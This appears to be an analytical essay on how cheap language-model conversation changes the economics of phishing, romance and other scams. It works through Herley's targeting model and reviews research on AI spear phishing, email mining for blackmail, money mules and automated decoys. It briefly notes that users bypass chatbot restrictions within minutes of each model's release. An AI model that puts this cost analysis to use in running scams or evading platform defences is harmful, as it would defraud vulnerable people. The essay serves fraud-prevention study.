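Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that human scammers are held back by the slow work of persuading people to send money, not by a shortage of replies. They accept Herley's explanation of the Nigerian letter as a way to save that work. They therefore think that an experiment popular with computer science students at the time misses the main risk. The students asked ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and checked whether they worked better than ordinary spam.

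Schneier and Raghavan expect language models to persuade well, partly because they make things up and state them confidently. This well-known fault is a problem in most jobs, but it helps a swindler who has to answer whatever a hostile or bemused target writes. One scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, day and night and in any language. They doubt that chatbot companies can prevent this, since users had found ways around the restrictions on each new model within minutes of its release.

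The article claims that conversation will get cheaper, which lowers C, the cost of a failed attempt. It also claims that many more people will fall for a subtle, flexible scammer than will believe a king of Nigeria wants to give them a billion dollars, which raises the victim density, d. The first claim only requires a model to do roughly as well as a low-paid worker. The second is harder to establish because the model must win over people whom today's scams don't fool, and the article offers no data on this.

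Two weeks later, an article in Fortune (2023) also suggested that spammers might no longer need absurd letters, but its reason was that AI could help them tailor messages to individuals. Tailored messages alone would not be enough. If they drew replies from many people who never paid, and humans still had to answer every reply, the scammer could lose money, as with the convincing letter in the previous section.

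### Elaborate cons on ordinary people

Manish Goregaokar, a software engineer on the security response team for the programming language Rust, applies similar reasoning to much more complicated frauds. Goregaokar made the argument in a blog post and then on a 2026 podcast by the finance writer Patrick McKenzie, *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. In the main example, a programmer hears from a company with a convincing website, goes through several interviews and is asked to sign a confidentiality agreement. Signing it requires logging in with an email account, and the fake login page captures the password. The programmer doesn't get the job, and the criminals read the programmer's email for months while they wait for the best moment to steal.

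Goregaokar stresses that none of this needs a language model. Criminals could always have built the website, staged the interviews and read the email, but the work was too expensive to do for an ordinary target. When the sums were large enough, they did it by hand. Goregaokar mentions a victim who was talked into giving scammers $50,000 over a series of phone calls. Now that models can do most of the tedious work cheaply, people who felt safe because they would never fall for a Nigerian prince email should expect more convincing scams. Goregaokar thinks older models are already good enough for much of this, but is less sure how well criminals can fake a live video call.

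There is good evidence that reading someone's email has become cheap. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. The cheapest services processed all the emails for about $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. Without human help, a model found material for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague.

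Carlini and colleagues write that attackers have almost always had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a great deal of effort on one valuable target, because putting that much effort into every target would take too much human work. They argue that language models remove this limit even though the models make mistakes, because an attacker whose model fails in 10% of attempts loses only 10% of the value. But they found that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely in 2025.

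There is less evidence that criminals have started doing this to ordinary people. Within days of Goregaokar's post, the Rust team heard from someone whose job interview included a coding exercise with malware hidden in it, and at least five prominent members of the Rust community reported similar approaches. Goregaokar doesn't say whether the attackers used a language model or whether anyone's computer was compromised. These were also unusually valuable targets, because many businesses run software that Rust developers write, so criminals might have gone after them even without automation.

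The best estimate of how cheaper labour affects profits comes from phishing. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 people, most of them recruited around universities. About 54% clicked on the link, whether a human expert or an AI system had researched the recipient and written the email. The expert took 30 minutes per email, while the AI system needed one minute of human time. Heiding and colleagues estimated the profit at $1.20 an hour for the expert and $98 an hour for the AI system, using a middling assumption about how many clicks lead to money and assuming the criminal could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour.

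Nearly all of that difference comes from speed. By the same figures, the expert makes a profit of about 60 cents per email and the system makes $1.63, less than three times as much, but the system sends 30 emails in the time the expert sends one.

These estimates leave out the work of turning a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this omission probably makes phishing look too profitable. They based the share of clicks that make money on legitimate online marketing. Schneier and Raghavan had called the omitted work the real limit on scams, and Schneier also co-wrote this paper. The study therefore gives an idea of how profitable fraud becomes if persuasion after the first contact is free, but doesn't test that assumption.

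### When a failure costs two cents

Herley's formulas let us calculate how much difference cheap persuasion could make. Suppose a scammer can reach a million people, of whom 100 (one in 10,000) are viable targets, and each success brings in $2,000. The scammer has the 90% selector from the previous section, whose two bell curves are centred on 0 and 1.81.

If a failure costs $20, the best slope is (1 − d)/d · C/G = 9,999 × 20/2,000, or about 100. The scammer should therefore pursue people down to the score that is 100 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. For these bell curves, the ratio at a score x is e^(1.81x − 1.64), where 1.64 is half of 1.81 squared. Setting this equal to 100 and solving for x gives the cut-off:

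x = (ln 100 + 1.64)/1.81 = 3.45

Only 0.028% of non-viable people score that high, which is about 280 people. About 5% of viable targets do, which is five people. The scammer has about 290 conversations, finds five victims and makes about $4,500.

If a failure costs two cents, the best slope falls to 0.1 and the cut-off falls to (ln 0.1 + 1.64)/1.81 = −0.37, which is below the average score of people who will never pay. The scammer now pursues 64% of non-viable people and more than 98% of viable ones, or about 640,000 conversations and 98 victims. The table also includes two costs in between.

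| Cost of a failure | Conversations | Victims | Conversations per victim | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 290 | 5 | 57 | $4,500 |
| $2 | 14,800 | 36 | 410 | $42,000 |
| $0.20 | 183,000 | 82 | 2,200 | $127,000 |
| $0.02 | 643,000 | 98 | 6,500 | $184,000 |

When the cost of a failure falls from $20 to two cents, the number of victims rises about 19-fold, while the number of conversations rises more than 2,000-fold. The number of victims soon levels off because there are only 100 viable targets. The first two cost reductions in the table add 77 victims, but the third adds only about 17 victims and 460,000 conversations. Measuring this scam by the number of messages would greatly overestimate the growth in harm.

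As failed attempts get cheaper, the selector becomes almost worthless. If each failure costs $20, pursuing all million people would lose nearly $20 million. At 20 cents it breaks even, and at two cents it earns $180,000, only about 2% less than careful selection does.

This calculation covers only Schneier and Raghavan's claim about cost. If a subtler scammer also doubled the number of viable targets to 200, and each failure cost two cents, the number of victims would rise to about 199.

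The example's assumptions favor the scammer. It assumes that anyone the scammer picks will have a conversation, but most people never answer a stranger. A scammer who gets 1,000 replies can't hold 640,000 conversations, however cheap they are. The cost of a failure also falls this far only if conversation accounted for all of it, and other parts of the business may still need human work.

The example also keeps G and d fixed. If one scammer were talking to most of a population, people would presumably warn each other, and d would fall. Other scammers could use the same models on the same victims. Heiding and colleagues similarly say that their own estimates may hold only until people adapt.

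### Plausible messages and smaller sums

If this view is right, scammers should start sending more plausible first messages. In the previous section's comparison of two letters, the absurd letter earns more than the convincing one only if each failed conversation costs more than $5.26. If each costs two cents, the convincing letter makes about $20,000 and the absurd one about $10,000. The comparison counts only people who reply, so cheap conversation doubles the number of victims instead of multiplying it by 19.

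Romance-baiting scammers can already afford to use bland "wrong number" openings with human workers, because a high gain per victim (G) lowers the best slope just as a low conversation cost (C) does. Cheap conversation would let scammers use equally ordinary openings in scams that take much less from each victim.

Better English is poor evidence that scammers have stopped filtering. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) reports that clumsy grammar has become useless as a warning sign, but a chatbot can correct a letter for someone who still answers every reply by hand. Deborah Schaffer, a linguist who has studied advance-fee emails, says in Dark Reading's *Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?* that many scammers were probably doing their best and weren't experts in English. It would be stronger evidence if scammers told a new kind of story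 and were also willing to talk to sceptics.

In 2025, a wave of scams against authors grew faster than any other scam seen by Writer Beware, a blog that tracks fraud against writers. The emails claimed to come from marketing experts, and later from book clubs, and praised the recipient's book with AI-generated plot details. Victoria Strauss, who runs the blog, traced the scams to Nigeria. The scammers no longer used the story of a prince and his fortune, and Nigerian intermediaries appeared only when it was time to pay. The scammers were willing to exchange long emails to calm a writer's doubts, and they kept writing after a refusal. Scammers who wanted to save their effort for the most gullible would have given up on these writers.

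The sums were small. Strauss heard of fees between $55 and $350 for an appearance at a book club. Sanford, in *Genre Grapevine*, describes playing along with a group that wanted $20 for each of 40 reviews, or $800. The group claimed to have 2,000 readers and invited Sanford to an online chat, where just over a dozen apparently fake members offered praise and asked questions. Sanford couldn't tell whether they were chatbots or one or two people with many accounts. The members soon became impatient and said other authors were waiting. This may have been a sales tactic, but a person with limited time may also still have had to run the chat.

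The scammers don't seem to have done very well. Many writers told Strauss that they had recognised the emails as scams or wanted to check, and only a handful had engaged with them. People who contact a blog about scams are probably more suspicious than most, so the share of all recipients who engaged could be higher. But Strauss thinks the scammers were undermining themselves, because an author who gets several gushing emails in quick succession stops believing any of them. One reader of the blog reported getting more than ten a day for months. The worked example leaves out the fall in d that this disbelief would cause.

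The model also predicts that small sums will become worth pursuing. Suppose each victim in the worked example brings in $70, the delivery fee in the furniture scam that Squire studied. If a failure costs $20, there is practically nobody worth talking to. At two cents a failure, the scammer should pursue about 69,000 people, including 63 victims, for a profit of about $3,000. Squire notes that such a scam could also be profitable if most of the conversations were with people who will pay, or if each payment were large enough to cover the failures.

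McKenzie expects the threshold to fall quickly. Someone posing as a Bloomberg reporter had recently tried to get McKenzie onto a video call, probably to install malware. McKenzie thinks that in early 2026 scammers would give this kind of individual attention to a rich technology professional, and that six to twelve months later they would give it to anyone able to buy a $500 gift card. This is an informed guess, with no cost figures behind it. In the worked example, though, if each victim yields $500, cutting the cost of a failure from $20 to two cents raises the best possible profit from about $150 to about $39,000.

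### Rare and specialised scams

Herley found that people are much safer when different people fall for different scams. Cheap conversation removes much of this protection. Suppose the 100 viable targets in the worked example fall into 20 groups of five, and each group would believe only its own scam. The scammer has to run 20 scams, each with a density of five viable targets in a million. At $20 per failed conversation, a scammer using the best strategy finds an average of 0.05 victims across all 20 scams, so the business isn't viable. At two cents, the scammer finds 70 victims in about two million conversations and earns about $100,000. Splitting up the targets therefore reduces the number of victims from 98 to 70 at two cents, whereas at $20 it would have protected almost everyone.

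The scammer also has to come up with 20 different stories. Carlini and colleagues describe the same obstacle in software. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so criminals have mostly ignored unpopular programs. They argue that language models make these programs worth attacking by cutting the cost of preparing each attack. A scam that suits only a small group of people is like an unpopular program, and models can write its story cheaply too.

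*The coming AI personal security nightmare* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of how specialised this could become. A stranger contributes small corrections to an Apple II emulator that hardly anyone but its author uses. Months later, the stranger joins an Apple II chat group with a technical question and a joke, then follows the author on social media. Few criminals would spend months of their own time on one hobbyist.

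One group can run many kinds of scam at once. OpenAI shut down a network in Cambodia whose members used ChatGPT for fake romances, cryptocurrency and gold investments, gambling bonuses and threats from invented police officers, according to a statement quoted in Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026). This doesn't show that ChatGPT made the variety possible, because companies in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied already had separate divisions for different scams.

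There must be some limit to how many more victims cheaper conversation can bring in. In Herley's extreme case of 10,000 scams that each work on one person in 10,000, making failures 1,000 times cheaper would raise the share of people the scammer catches from under 1% to about 90%. But that would take about 3,000 conversations with every person in the population. Nobody would answer that many strangers, so people would stop replying long before the scammer ran out of money.

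### Surviving a run of failures

The lower cost of failed attempts should help small operators most. At $20 an attempt, the $10,000 budget in Herley's example covers 500 attempts. At two cents, it covers 500,000, which would produce about 77 victims even at the low success rate in the last row of the table, one victim in 6,500 conversations.

A scammer who follows the cheap strategy fails much more often but risks less money. At two cents a failure, the scammer has a 1% chance of going 30,000 conversations without a payment, which would cost $600. At $20 a failure, an equally unlucky scammer goes about 260 conversations without a payment and loses $5,200, more than half the budget. If failures cost only two cents, scammers with little money would no longer need to be choosier than the formula implies they should be.

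Scammers could also afford to escape Herley's Catch-22 by collecting examples of people who paid. If one person in 100,000 is viable, finding 200 of them takes 20 million random attempts. Those attempts would cost $400 million at $20 each but $400,000 at two cents each, and 200 victims paying $2,000 each would cover the lower cost.

A few people may already be able to target a whole profession. In Writer Beware's *Return of the Nigerian Prince Redux* (2025), Strauss infers that a relatively small number of people probably run the book scams. Even if that's right, nobody outside the scams knows how much these people earn or how much of the writing they still do themselves.

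Small operators would still need the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their phishing system took 260 hours to develop, which would cost about $16,000 at an engineer's wage, more than the entire $10,000 budget. With that cost included, a criminal would have to target about 2,800 people to break even under the most favourable assumption about clicks, and about 46,000 under the least favourable. But scammers don't have to build everything themselves. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that, according to a team leader, a copy of a fake investment website with its source code cost a little over $200. If conversation software sells for a similar price, development costs will not keep small operators out.

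## The case that scammers must still choose their targets

The estimate of 98 victims in a million people assumes that a failed attempt costs two cents, which covers only the conversation. But scammers also lose accounts, risk exposure, and need skilled staff and bank accounts to collect the money. If these costs come to even a dollar or two per failure, pursuing everyone still loses money.

### What a failure costs besides conversation

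In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) asked why insecure computers had never caused the disasters that experts had predicted for decades. He answered that the online world depends on the physical one, where institutions, laws and records slow criminals down. Breaking into a system often brings little immediate gain and leaves traces. To profit on a large scale, criminals usually need more people, for example to launder the money, and larger groups make more mistakes. Herley uses these obstacles to explain why most attacks take some effort for every target.

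In a long scam, the costs arise at different points:

| Cost | When the scammer pays it | Effect in Herley's model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | With everyone who replies | Raises C |
| Accounts and phone numbers | When a platform bans them | Raises C |
| Exposure | When someone reports the scam | Raises C, especially for large scams |
| Skilled staff for extraction | With everyone who reaches the last stage | Raises C if the person backs out, lowers G if they pay |
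| Mule accounts | With each payment, or when someone reports the account | Mostly lowers G and limits the number of payments |

Platforms ban accounts in very large numbers. Meta (2026) reports removing over 1.8 million accounts in three months for suspected sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). CNA's *Meta takes action against 3.7 million scam-linked 'shell pages' and accounts* (2026) reports that the company acted against 3.7 million scam-linked pages and accounts in an operation with the Singapore police. These totals don't show how much the scammers lost, because many of the accounts may have been cheap to replace.

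Some accounts are very cheap. Platforms often check new users by texting a code to their phone, and University of Cambridge researchers track the prices of services that bypass this check. A throwaway number typically costs less than 30 cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives averages of 8 cents for Facebook and 11 cents for TikTok, with higher prices for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number. But a convincing profile can cost far more. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam compounds often set up dating and social media profiles with identity documents costing $70 to $100.

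The cost per failure depends on how many people the scammer can talk to before losing the account. A 10-cent account that lasts for five conversations adds two cents to the cost of each, while a $100 profile that lasts for 50 adds $2.

Exposure could easily add as much. If one in every 500 people who see through a scam reports it, and each report costs the scammer $1,000 in lost accounts, websites and unfinished conversations, each failure costs $2 on average. An absurd letter avoids most of this cost, because people who delete it have almost nothing to report. Someone who chats for a week may have a phone number, a website and perhaps payment details to pass on. *Send to which account?* (2025), a study of automated scambaiting, notes that victims' reports can expose bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and internet addresses.

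A report can also lead to action against more than the account it names. Meta described its work with the Singapore police as a move from removing individual accounts to dismantling whole networks. In another operation, in June 2026, companies working with the FBI deleted over 1.4 million accounts, and the authorities seized millions of dollars in cryptocurrency and arrested 63 people (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI*).

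The risk grows with the size of the scam. If one in 500 failures leads to a report, the careful scammer with 290 conversations would probably face one report or none. The scammer with 643,000 conversations would face nearly 1,300, and a platform is much more likely to notice a pattern among that many. The cost of each failure could therefore rise as the scammer pursues more people, but it is constant in the model.

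### The same example with $2 left over

Suppose that $18 of the $20 cost of a failure in the worked example pays for human conversation and the other $2 covers accounts and exposure. Language models cut the $18 to two cents but leave the $2 unchanged. If we ignore the two cents, the best slope falls from about 100 to about 10, and the scammer pursues 36% of viable targets and about 1.5% of everyone else.

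| | Human conversation | Automated, with $2 of other costs | Automated, with no other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | $20 | $2 | $0.02 |
| Conversations | 290 | 14,800 | 643,000 |
| Victims per million people | 5 | 36 | 98 |
| Profit from the best selection | $4,500 | $42,000 | $184,000 |
| Result of pursuing everyone | −$19.8 million | −$1.8 million | $180,000 |

Automation has cut the cost by 90%, and the number of victims rises about sevenfold. This is a serious increase in harm, but 62 people who would otherwise have paid still escape because of the remaining $2 cost. The scammer must also still choose targets, because pursuing everyone would lose $1.8 million.

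Pursuing everyone is profitable only if each failed attempt costs less than 20 cents in total, so showing that a chatbot can hold a conversation for two cents doesn't prove that scammers can stop choosing their targets. The 20-cent limit assumes that each victim brings in $2,000. For a scam that brings in $20,000 per victim, the limit would be $2.

However, the convincing letter in the earlier comparison still earns more than the absurd one if a failure costs $2, making $16,000 against $9,800. It earns more whenever a failure costs less than $5.26. People who answer a letter are much more likely to be viable than people on a random mailing list, so it can make sense to talk to all of them. The scammer can then put off choosing among them until the next expensive step.

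### Choosing during the conversation

Suppose a model does all the early talking and then, as low-level workers in scam compounds do now, hands promising targets to a human closer, whose time costs $200 per target. Someone who pays brings in a net gain of $5,000. If p is the chance that a target will pay, the expected return from a handover is:

p × $5,000 − (1 − p) × $200

This is positive when p is greater than 200/5,200, or about 3.8%. Herley gives the same threshold, C/(G + C), for pursuing everyone, but here it applies to one person late in the funnel. The cost of the early conversation doesn't affect the threshold because the scammer has already spent that money.

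Suppose 10,000 people reply and 100 of them, or 1%, would pay. Handing everyone to a closer would lose almost $1.5 million, so the model has to identify people who are more likely than average to pay. A sign of interest, such as agreeing to move to a private messaging app, might be three times as common among people who would pay as among those who wouldn't. Seeing that sign would raise the odds of payment from 1:99 to 3:99, a 2.9% chance, which is still too low to justify a handover. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the odds to 9:99, or 8.3%, which is high enough.

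Human scammers already watch for such signs. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers drop people who have little money, reply infrequently, keep expressing doubts or fail to form an emotional bond. But each extra day of watching takes up a worker's time. When conversation is cheap, the scammer can wait for more evidence and so make better choices. The table applies Herley's three selectors to the 10,000 replies and leaves out the cost of the early conversations:

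| Selection | People the closer talks to | Victims | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | −$1,480,000 |
| 90% accurate | 530 | 56 | $184,000 |
| 95% accurate | 464 | 72 | $280,000 |
| 99% accurate | 282 | 89 | $406,000 |

Going from 90% to 99% accuracy raises the number of victims from 56 to 89, even though the closer talks to only about half as many people. So scammers can remain selective and still catch most viable targets. A cheap, informative conversation can be much worse for those targets than a crude letter that puts half of them off.

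Herley's Catch-22 is less of a problem here, because one in a hundred people who reply is viable. With the 90% selector, four batches of 10,000 replies would produce more than 200 paying victims, along with a transcript of everything each wrote before paying.

Scammers still can't always tell from a conversation who will pay. Some people believe the story until they have to send money, and before that they may look just like future victims. Others try to pay, but their bank stops them.

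Closers may also be in short supply. In the compound operation of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 13% of the staff, about 39 people, handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems. If models send closers far more candidates than they can handle, a target with a 4% chance of paying is no longer worth pursuing, because closers could spend that time on a better one.

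### Getting the money out

Thieves who steal bank passwords have long faced a shortage of mules, the people they need to turn a reversible payment into an irreversible one. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain why thieves need them. Banks in the United States must refund most unauthorised electronic transfers, so they try to make sure that they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password.

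Suppose the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim notices, the bank refunds them and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief has gained $8,100, and the mule has lost the same amount. In effect, the thief has robbed the mule and used the victim's money only to make the mule's job look real.

Passwords are much easier to get than mules. Florêncio and Herley cite a study that found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days on one network of infected computers, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Most mules handle only one transfer, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, so emptying all those accounts could take roughly that many mules a year. A Cisco report suggested that stolen logins might outnumber the transfers mules could handle by as much as 10,000 to one. Florêncio and Herley conclude that thieves probably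 empty only the most promising accounts.

In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley add that a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud, because thieves already have more passwords than they can use. By the same reasoning, if scammers can't collect from everyone who is ready to pay, persuading more people won't increase the number of victims.

Unlike a high cost per failure, a mule shortage limits successes directly. Suppose the scammer in the worked example can collect only 20 payments. At $20 a failure, the limit makes no difference because there are only five victims. At two cents, 98 people would pay, but the scammer can collect from only 20 of them and needs about 4,000 conversations to find those 20. Cheap conversation then quadruples the number of victims instead of raising it almost 20-fold. The scammer could still make more money by looking for richer victims.

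Failed scams can use up mule accounts too. If a target asks where to send the money and then reports the account, the scammer may lose the account without receiving anything. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) therefore models mule accounts as a limited stock and has the scammer reassess after each exchange whether the target is genuine. Scammers have good reason to resolve most of their doubts about a target before giving out payment details.

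But the evidence on stolen passwords only partly applies to scams, because scam victims usually send the money themselves. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation that found the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023. A bank that doesn't refund the victim has less reason to try to recover the money. Many scams also use cryptocurrency, which the victim can send straight to the scammer's wallet.

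Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years through accounts linked to scams. That is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of launderers among large syndicates. A newcomer who takes bank transfers and has no launderers may have much more trouble moving money.

### When every scammer can talk to everyone

Each example so far has had one scammer with no rivals, but cheap conversation would be available to rivals too. Herley and Florêncio (2008) argue in *A Profitless Endeavor* that phishing suffers from a tragedy of the commons, like an open fishing ground. Each boat gains by catching more fish, but if every boat does so, fewer fish are left to breed and the total catch falls.

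In their model, the "fish" are dollars that phishers could steal. The stock slowly recovers, for example as new people and money come online. Each theft shrinks the stock and may make the victim more careful with the money that remains. More phishing brings in more money per year up to a point, after which the stock shrinks so much that extra effort reduces the yearly total.

Nobody can keep new phishers out, so they keep joining as long as phishing pays better than their other options. They stop joining when the average return per hour falls to the cost of an hour, including what the person could have earned elsewhere. At that point, phishers together earn no more than they gave up to phish. A single boss who controlled all phishing would stop adding phishers sooner.

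To see what happens when an hour of work gets cheaper, suppose scammers earn an average of $10 an hour when almost nobody is competing, and that the average falls by $1 for every 1,000 hours scammers collectively work.

| Cost of an hour | Total hours worked | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2,000 | $16,000 |
| $4 | 6,000 | $24,000 |
| $1 | 9,000 | $9,000 |

Scammers here can steal at most $25,000, which they reach at 5,000 hours of work. When the cost drops from $4 to $1, they work 50% more but steal less than half as much. Herley and Florêncio expected better automation to have this effect on phishing, and thought total losses were probably already falling. On this view, a growing volume of phishing emails is a sign that phishers are struggling.

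But when the cost drops from $8 to $4, the total rises. Herley and Florêncio accept that this can happen if costs start high enough, but they argue that phishing had passed that stage, partly because a survey estimated that 66% of people had already received phishing emails. Long scams are different because, although almost everyone has received a scam message, the need for human labour has kept scammers from having weeks of conversation with most people. If that need has kept the industry below its peak, cheaper conversation would increase total losses, at least at first.

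Recent figures don't suggest that scammers have run out of victims. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, according to Satyam and colleagues. The total covers many crimes besides phishing, and some of the rise may come from better reporting or from more money being online.

Competition by itself also does little to protect victims. If ten scammers chase the same person, nine waste their time, but the person still loses money. Newcomers can do better by approaching people the others have passed over. Being approached so often does make people wary, however, and that wariness protects them.

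Suppose this wariness reduces the number of viable targets in the worked example from 100 in a million to ten. At two cents a failure, pursuing everyone then only breaks even. The scammer does better with the 90% selector, which finds about eight victims and earns about $12,700. If people become any warier, pursuing everyone loses money, even when conversation is nearly free. With $2 of other costs, the scammer finds only half a victim per million people on average.

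Poor returns might not reduce the number of scammers, because stories of easy money attract replacements. Herley and Florêncio suggest that experienced phishers may earn more by selling services to beginners than by phishing. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI use in cybercrime communities, quotes a user who similarly thinks that most people fail while "a few become gurus and pretend they're successful".

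### If the other costs fall too

People who expect scammers to stop filtering their targets can reply that the cost of conversation is only the first to fall. The security company Human Security bought and took apart a phone farm, a set of devices for running many fake accounts. The farm combines cheap or rented phones, control software, and AI that writes automation scripts and manages scam conversations. The company estimates that such an operation costs $2,790 a month (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*).

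Whether that is cheap enough depends on how long the conversations last. If the farm could handle the worked example's 14,800 conversations in one month, each would cost about 19 cents, just below the 20-cent limit for pursuing everyone. If it instead ran 300 romance scams at once for a month, each scam would cost $9.30. Neither figure includes the cost of exposure, and the estimate doesn't show how quickly platforms would ban the accounts.

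Identity checks may become easier to pass as well. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* describes discussions of using fake images and video to verify accounts, and of AI tools for getting around identity checks on social networks. But talk of using deepfakes for commercial fraud is still largely speculative in these communities.

Scams need closers mainly when they take large sums. In the $70 furniture scam that Squire simulated, a model handled the whole sale, so nobody had to decide whether to hand the buyer over. Automation also leaves fewer people to make the mistakes that Odlyzko counts on. If a syndicate replaced the 87% of its workers who do the talking, police would have far fewer people to find or question.

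The supply of mules also depends partly on persuasion. Florêncio and Herley describe recruiters who offer work-at-home jobs with titles such as "account manager" or "secret shopper". A model that can keep up a fake romance can presumably conduct a fake job interview too. Automated conversation could therefore ease the mule shortage that limits how much scammers gain from it.

However, banks may close the accounts of the mules a scammer recruits. They can look for customers who receive money and quickly send most of it on, and can ask the sending banks whether the original payments were genuine. Florêncio and Herley point out that such checks greatly shorten the time a mule is useful. A scammer who recruits ten times as many mules gains nothing if each account lasts a tenth as long.

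## The case that defenders can make conversation expensive again

Herley suggested that defenders could add to a scammer's costs by planting plausible fake targets who take up time and never pay. Volunteers already did this by hand, mostly for fun. Language models can now do this scambaiting on a large scale. But if the scammer also automates the conversation, each wasted exchange may cost the scammer only a few cents.

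### Diluting the victims

Decoys lower the victim density, d. Herley calculates the effect for a scammer who uses the 90% selector and gains as much from one success as he loses on 20 failures. The share of the population that pays falls 45-fold when viable targets drop from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and 3,500-fold when they drop from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because this scam was hopeless before anyone added decoys. In the earlier example of 200 million people, the scammer's best strategy catches an average of only 0.15 of the 2,000 viable targets. Decoys also add people to the population without removing any viable targets, so if the scammer can still reach everyone, the number of victims falls about 350-fold in the second case, not 3,500-fold, and about 4.5-fold in the first.

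Cheap conversation weakens the effect much further. The formula for the best slope is (1 − d)/d · C/G, so cutting d to a tenth raises the slope about as much as making each failure ten times as expensive. The table adds nine million decoys to the worked example's million people, on the assumption that decoys look no more promising to the scammer than anyone else who won't pay.

| Cost of a failure | Victims without decoys | Victims with nine million decoys |
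|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 | 0.2 |
| $2 | 36 | 5 |
| $0.20 | 82 | 36 |
| $0.02 | 98 | 82 |

When each failed attempt costs the scammer $20, the decoys almost end the scam, but at two cents they save 16 people out of 98. To offset that entire drop in cost, defenders would need almost a billion decoys for a million people.

In practice defenders could use far fewer fake addresses, because most real people never reply and a decoy always can. In the invented funnel from the first section, a million messages brought 1,000 replies, so 9,000 decoys would raise the number of replies tenfold. If each decoy took as much work as the average person who doesn't pay, they would cost a human operation about $52,000 in wages, while five payments of $2,000 would bring in only $10,000. An automated operation would spend about $520 on the same decoys, a small fraction of that income.

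### A game between scammer and decoy

Satyam and colleagues model this contest as a game in which both sides use software. The scammer can't tell whether the other party is a genuine victim or a decoy. The conversation moves from building trust to a cover story, then a request for money, and finally the details of where to send it. The decoy's main aim is to get those details.

After each turn the scammer sees a green, yellow or red signal. Genuine victims give green 70% of the time, yellow 25% and red 5%. For decoys the baseline figures are 20%, 50% and 30%, and a decoy that asks directly about accounts gives more reds. The scammer updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose 30% of the other parties are decoys, so that the scammer starts out 70% sure that the person is real. After one red signal the belief falls to:

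0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30) = 28%

A green signal would have raised it to 89%. The scammer then decides whether to continue or quit, and a more confident scammer moves through the stages faster.

| Event | Scammer's points | Defender's points |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn with a decoy | −5 | +3 |
| Each turn with a genuine victim | 0 | |
| A genuine victim pays | +100 | |
| The scammer quits | −20 | 0 |
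| A decoy gets the payment details | 0 | +150 |

The game only loosely matches real scams. Satyam and colleagues chose the cost per turn and the penalty for quitting to roughly match a real scambaiting deployment, in which about 32% of the scammers who replied gave payment details. The game's figure is 22.9%, because settings that came closer to 32% made scammers almost never quit. The researchers also matched the chance that a conversation starts, but they assumed most of the other values, including how often each signal appears.

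Each turn with a decoy costs the scammer a twentieth of a payment, which is a lot for an automated scam. If a payment were $2,000, each turn would cost $100, five times the cost of an entire failed attempt by a human in the worked example. In Squire's $70 furniture scam, each turn would cost $3.50, while Squire's complete conversations cost at most 1.5 cents each.

The game also has no ordinary time-wasters. Every player is either a decoy or a genuine victim, and about half of the victims pay. Herley's scammers struggle because most of the people who reply to them are neither decoys nor genuine victims.

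### When scamming stops paying

Satyam and colleagues raised the share of decoys among the parties scammers talked to from 5% to 80% and recalculated the best strategies each time. The scammer's average profit turned negative at a share between 55% and 60%. Scammers quit fewer than 1% of conversations at the lowest share and 77.6% at the highest, while the proportion of decoys that obtained payment details fell from 39.4% to 3.5%.

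Defenders who mainly want information should therefore use fewer decoys than those who want to ruin the scammer. Disclosures peaked at about 81 per 1,000 conversations, when decoys made up about 45% of the other parties.

Over most of this range, a real victim who got into a conversation still had about a 50% chance of paying. Below the break-even point, decoys protect people mainly by keeping the scammer busy. That helps if a human scammer would otherwise be calling someone else, but software can talk to the decoy and the victim at the same time.

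The researchers describe the thresholds as properties of the baseline model, not forecasts. The break-even point depends especially on the 20-point penalty for quitting. Without it, a scammer who expected to lose money could quit before the first turn and lose nothing, so the best strategy could never make a loss. The penalty might represent what real scammers spend to find someone who replies, but the researchers did not measure that.

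They also cut the scammer's cost per turn to an eighth, with decoys at about their baseline share of 30%. The scammer's profit per conversation rose from 29.3 to 40.1 points, and the scammer stopped quitting. The penalty for quitting now equaled the cost of 32 turns with a decoy, more than any conversation in the game lasted, so the scammer had no reason to leave.

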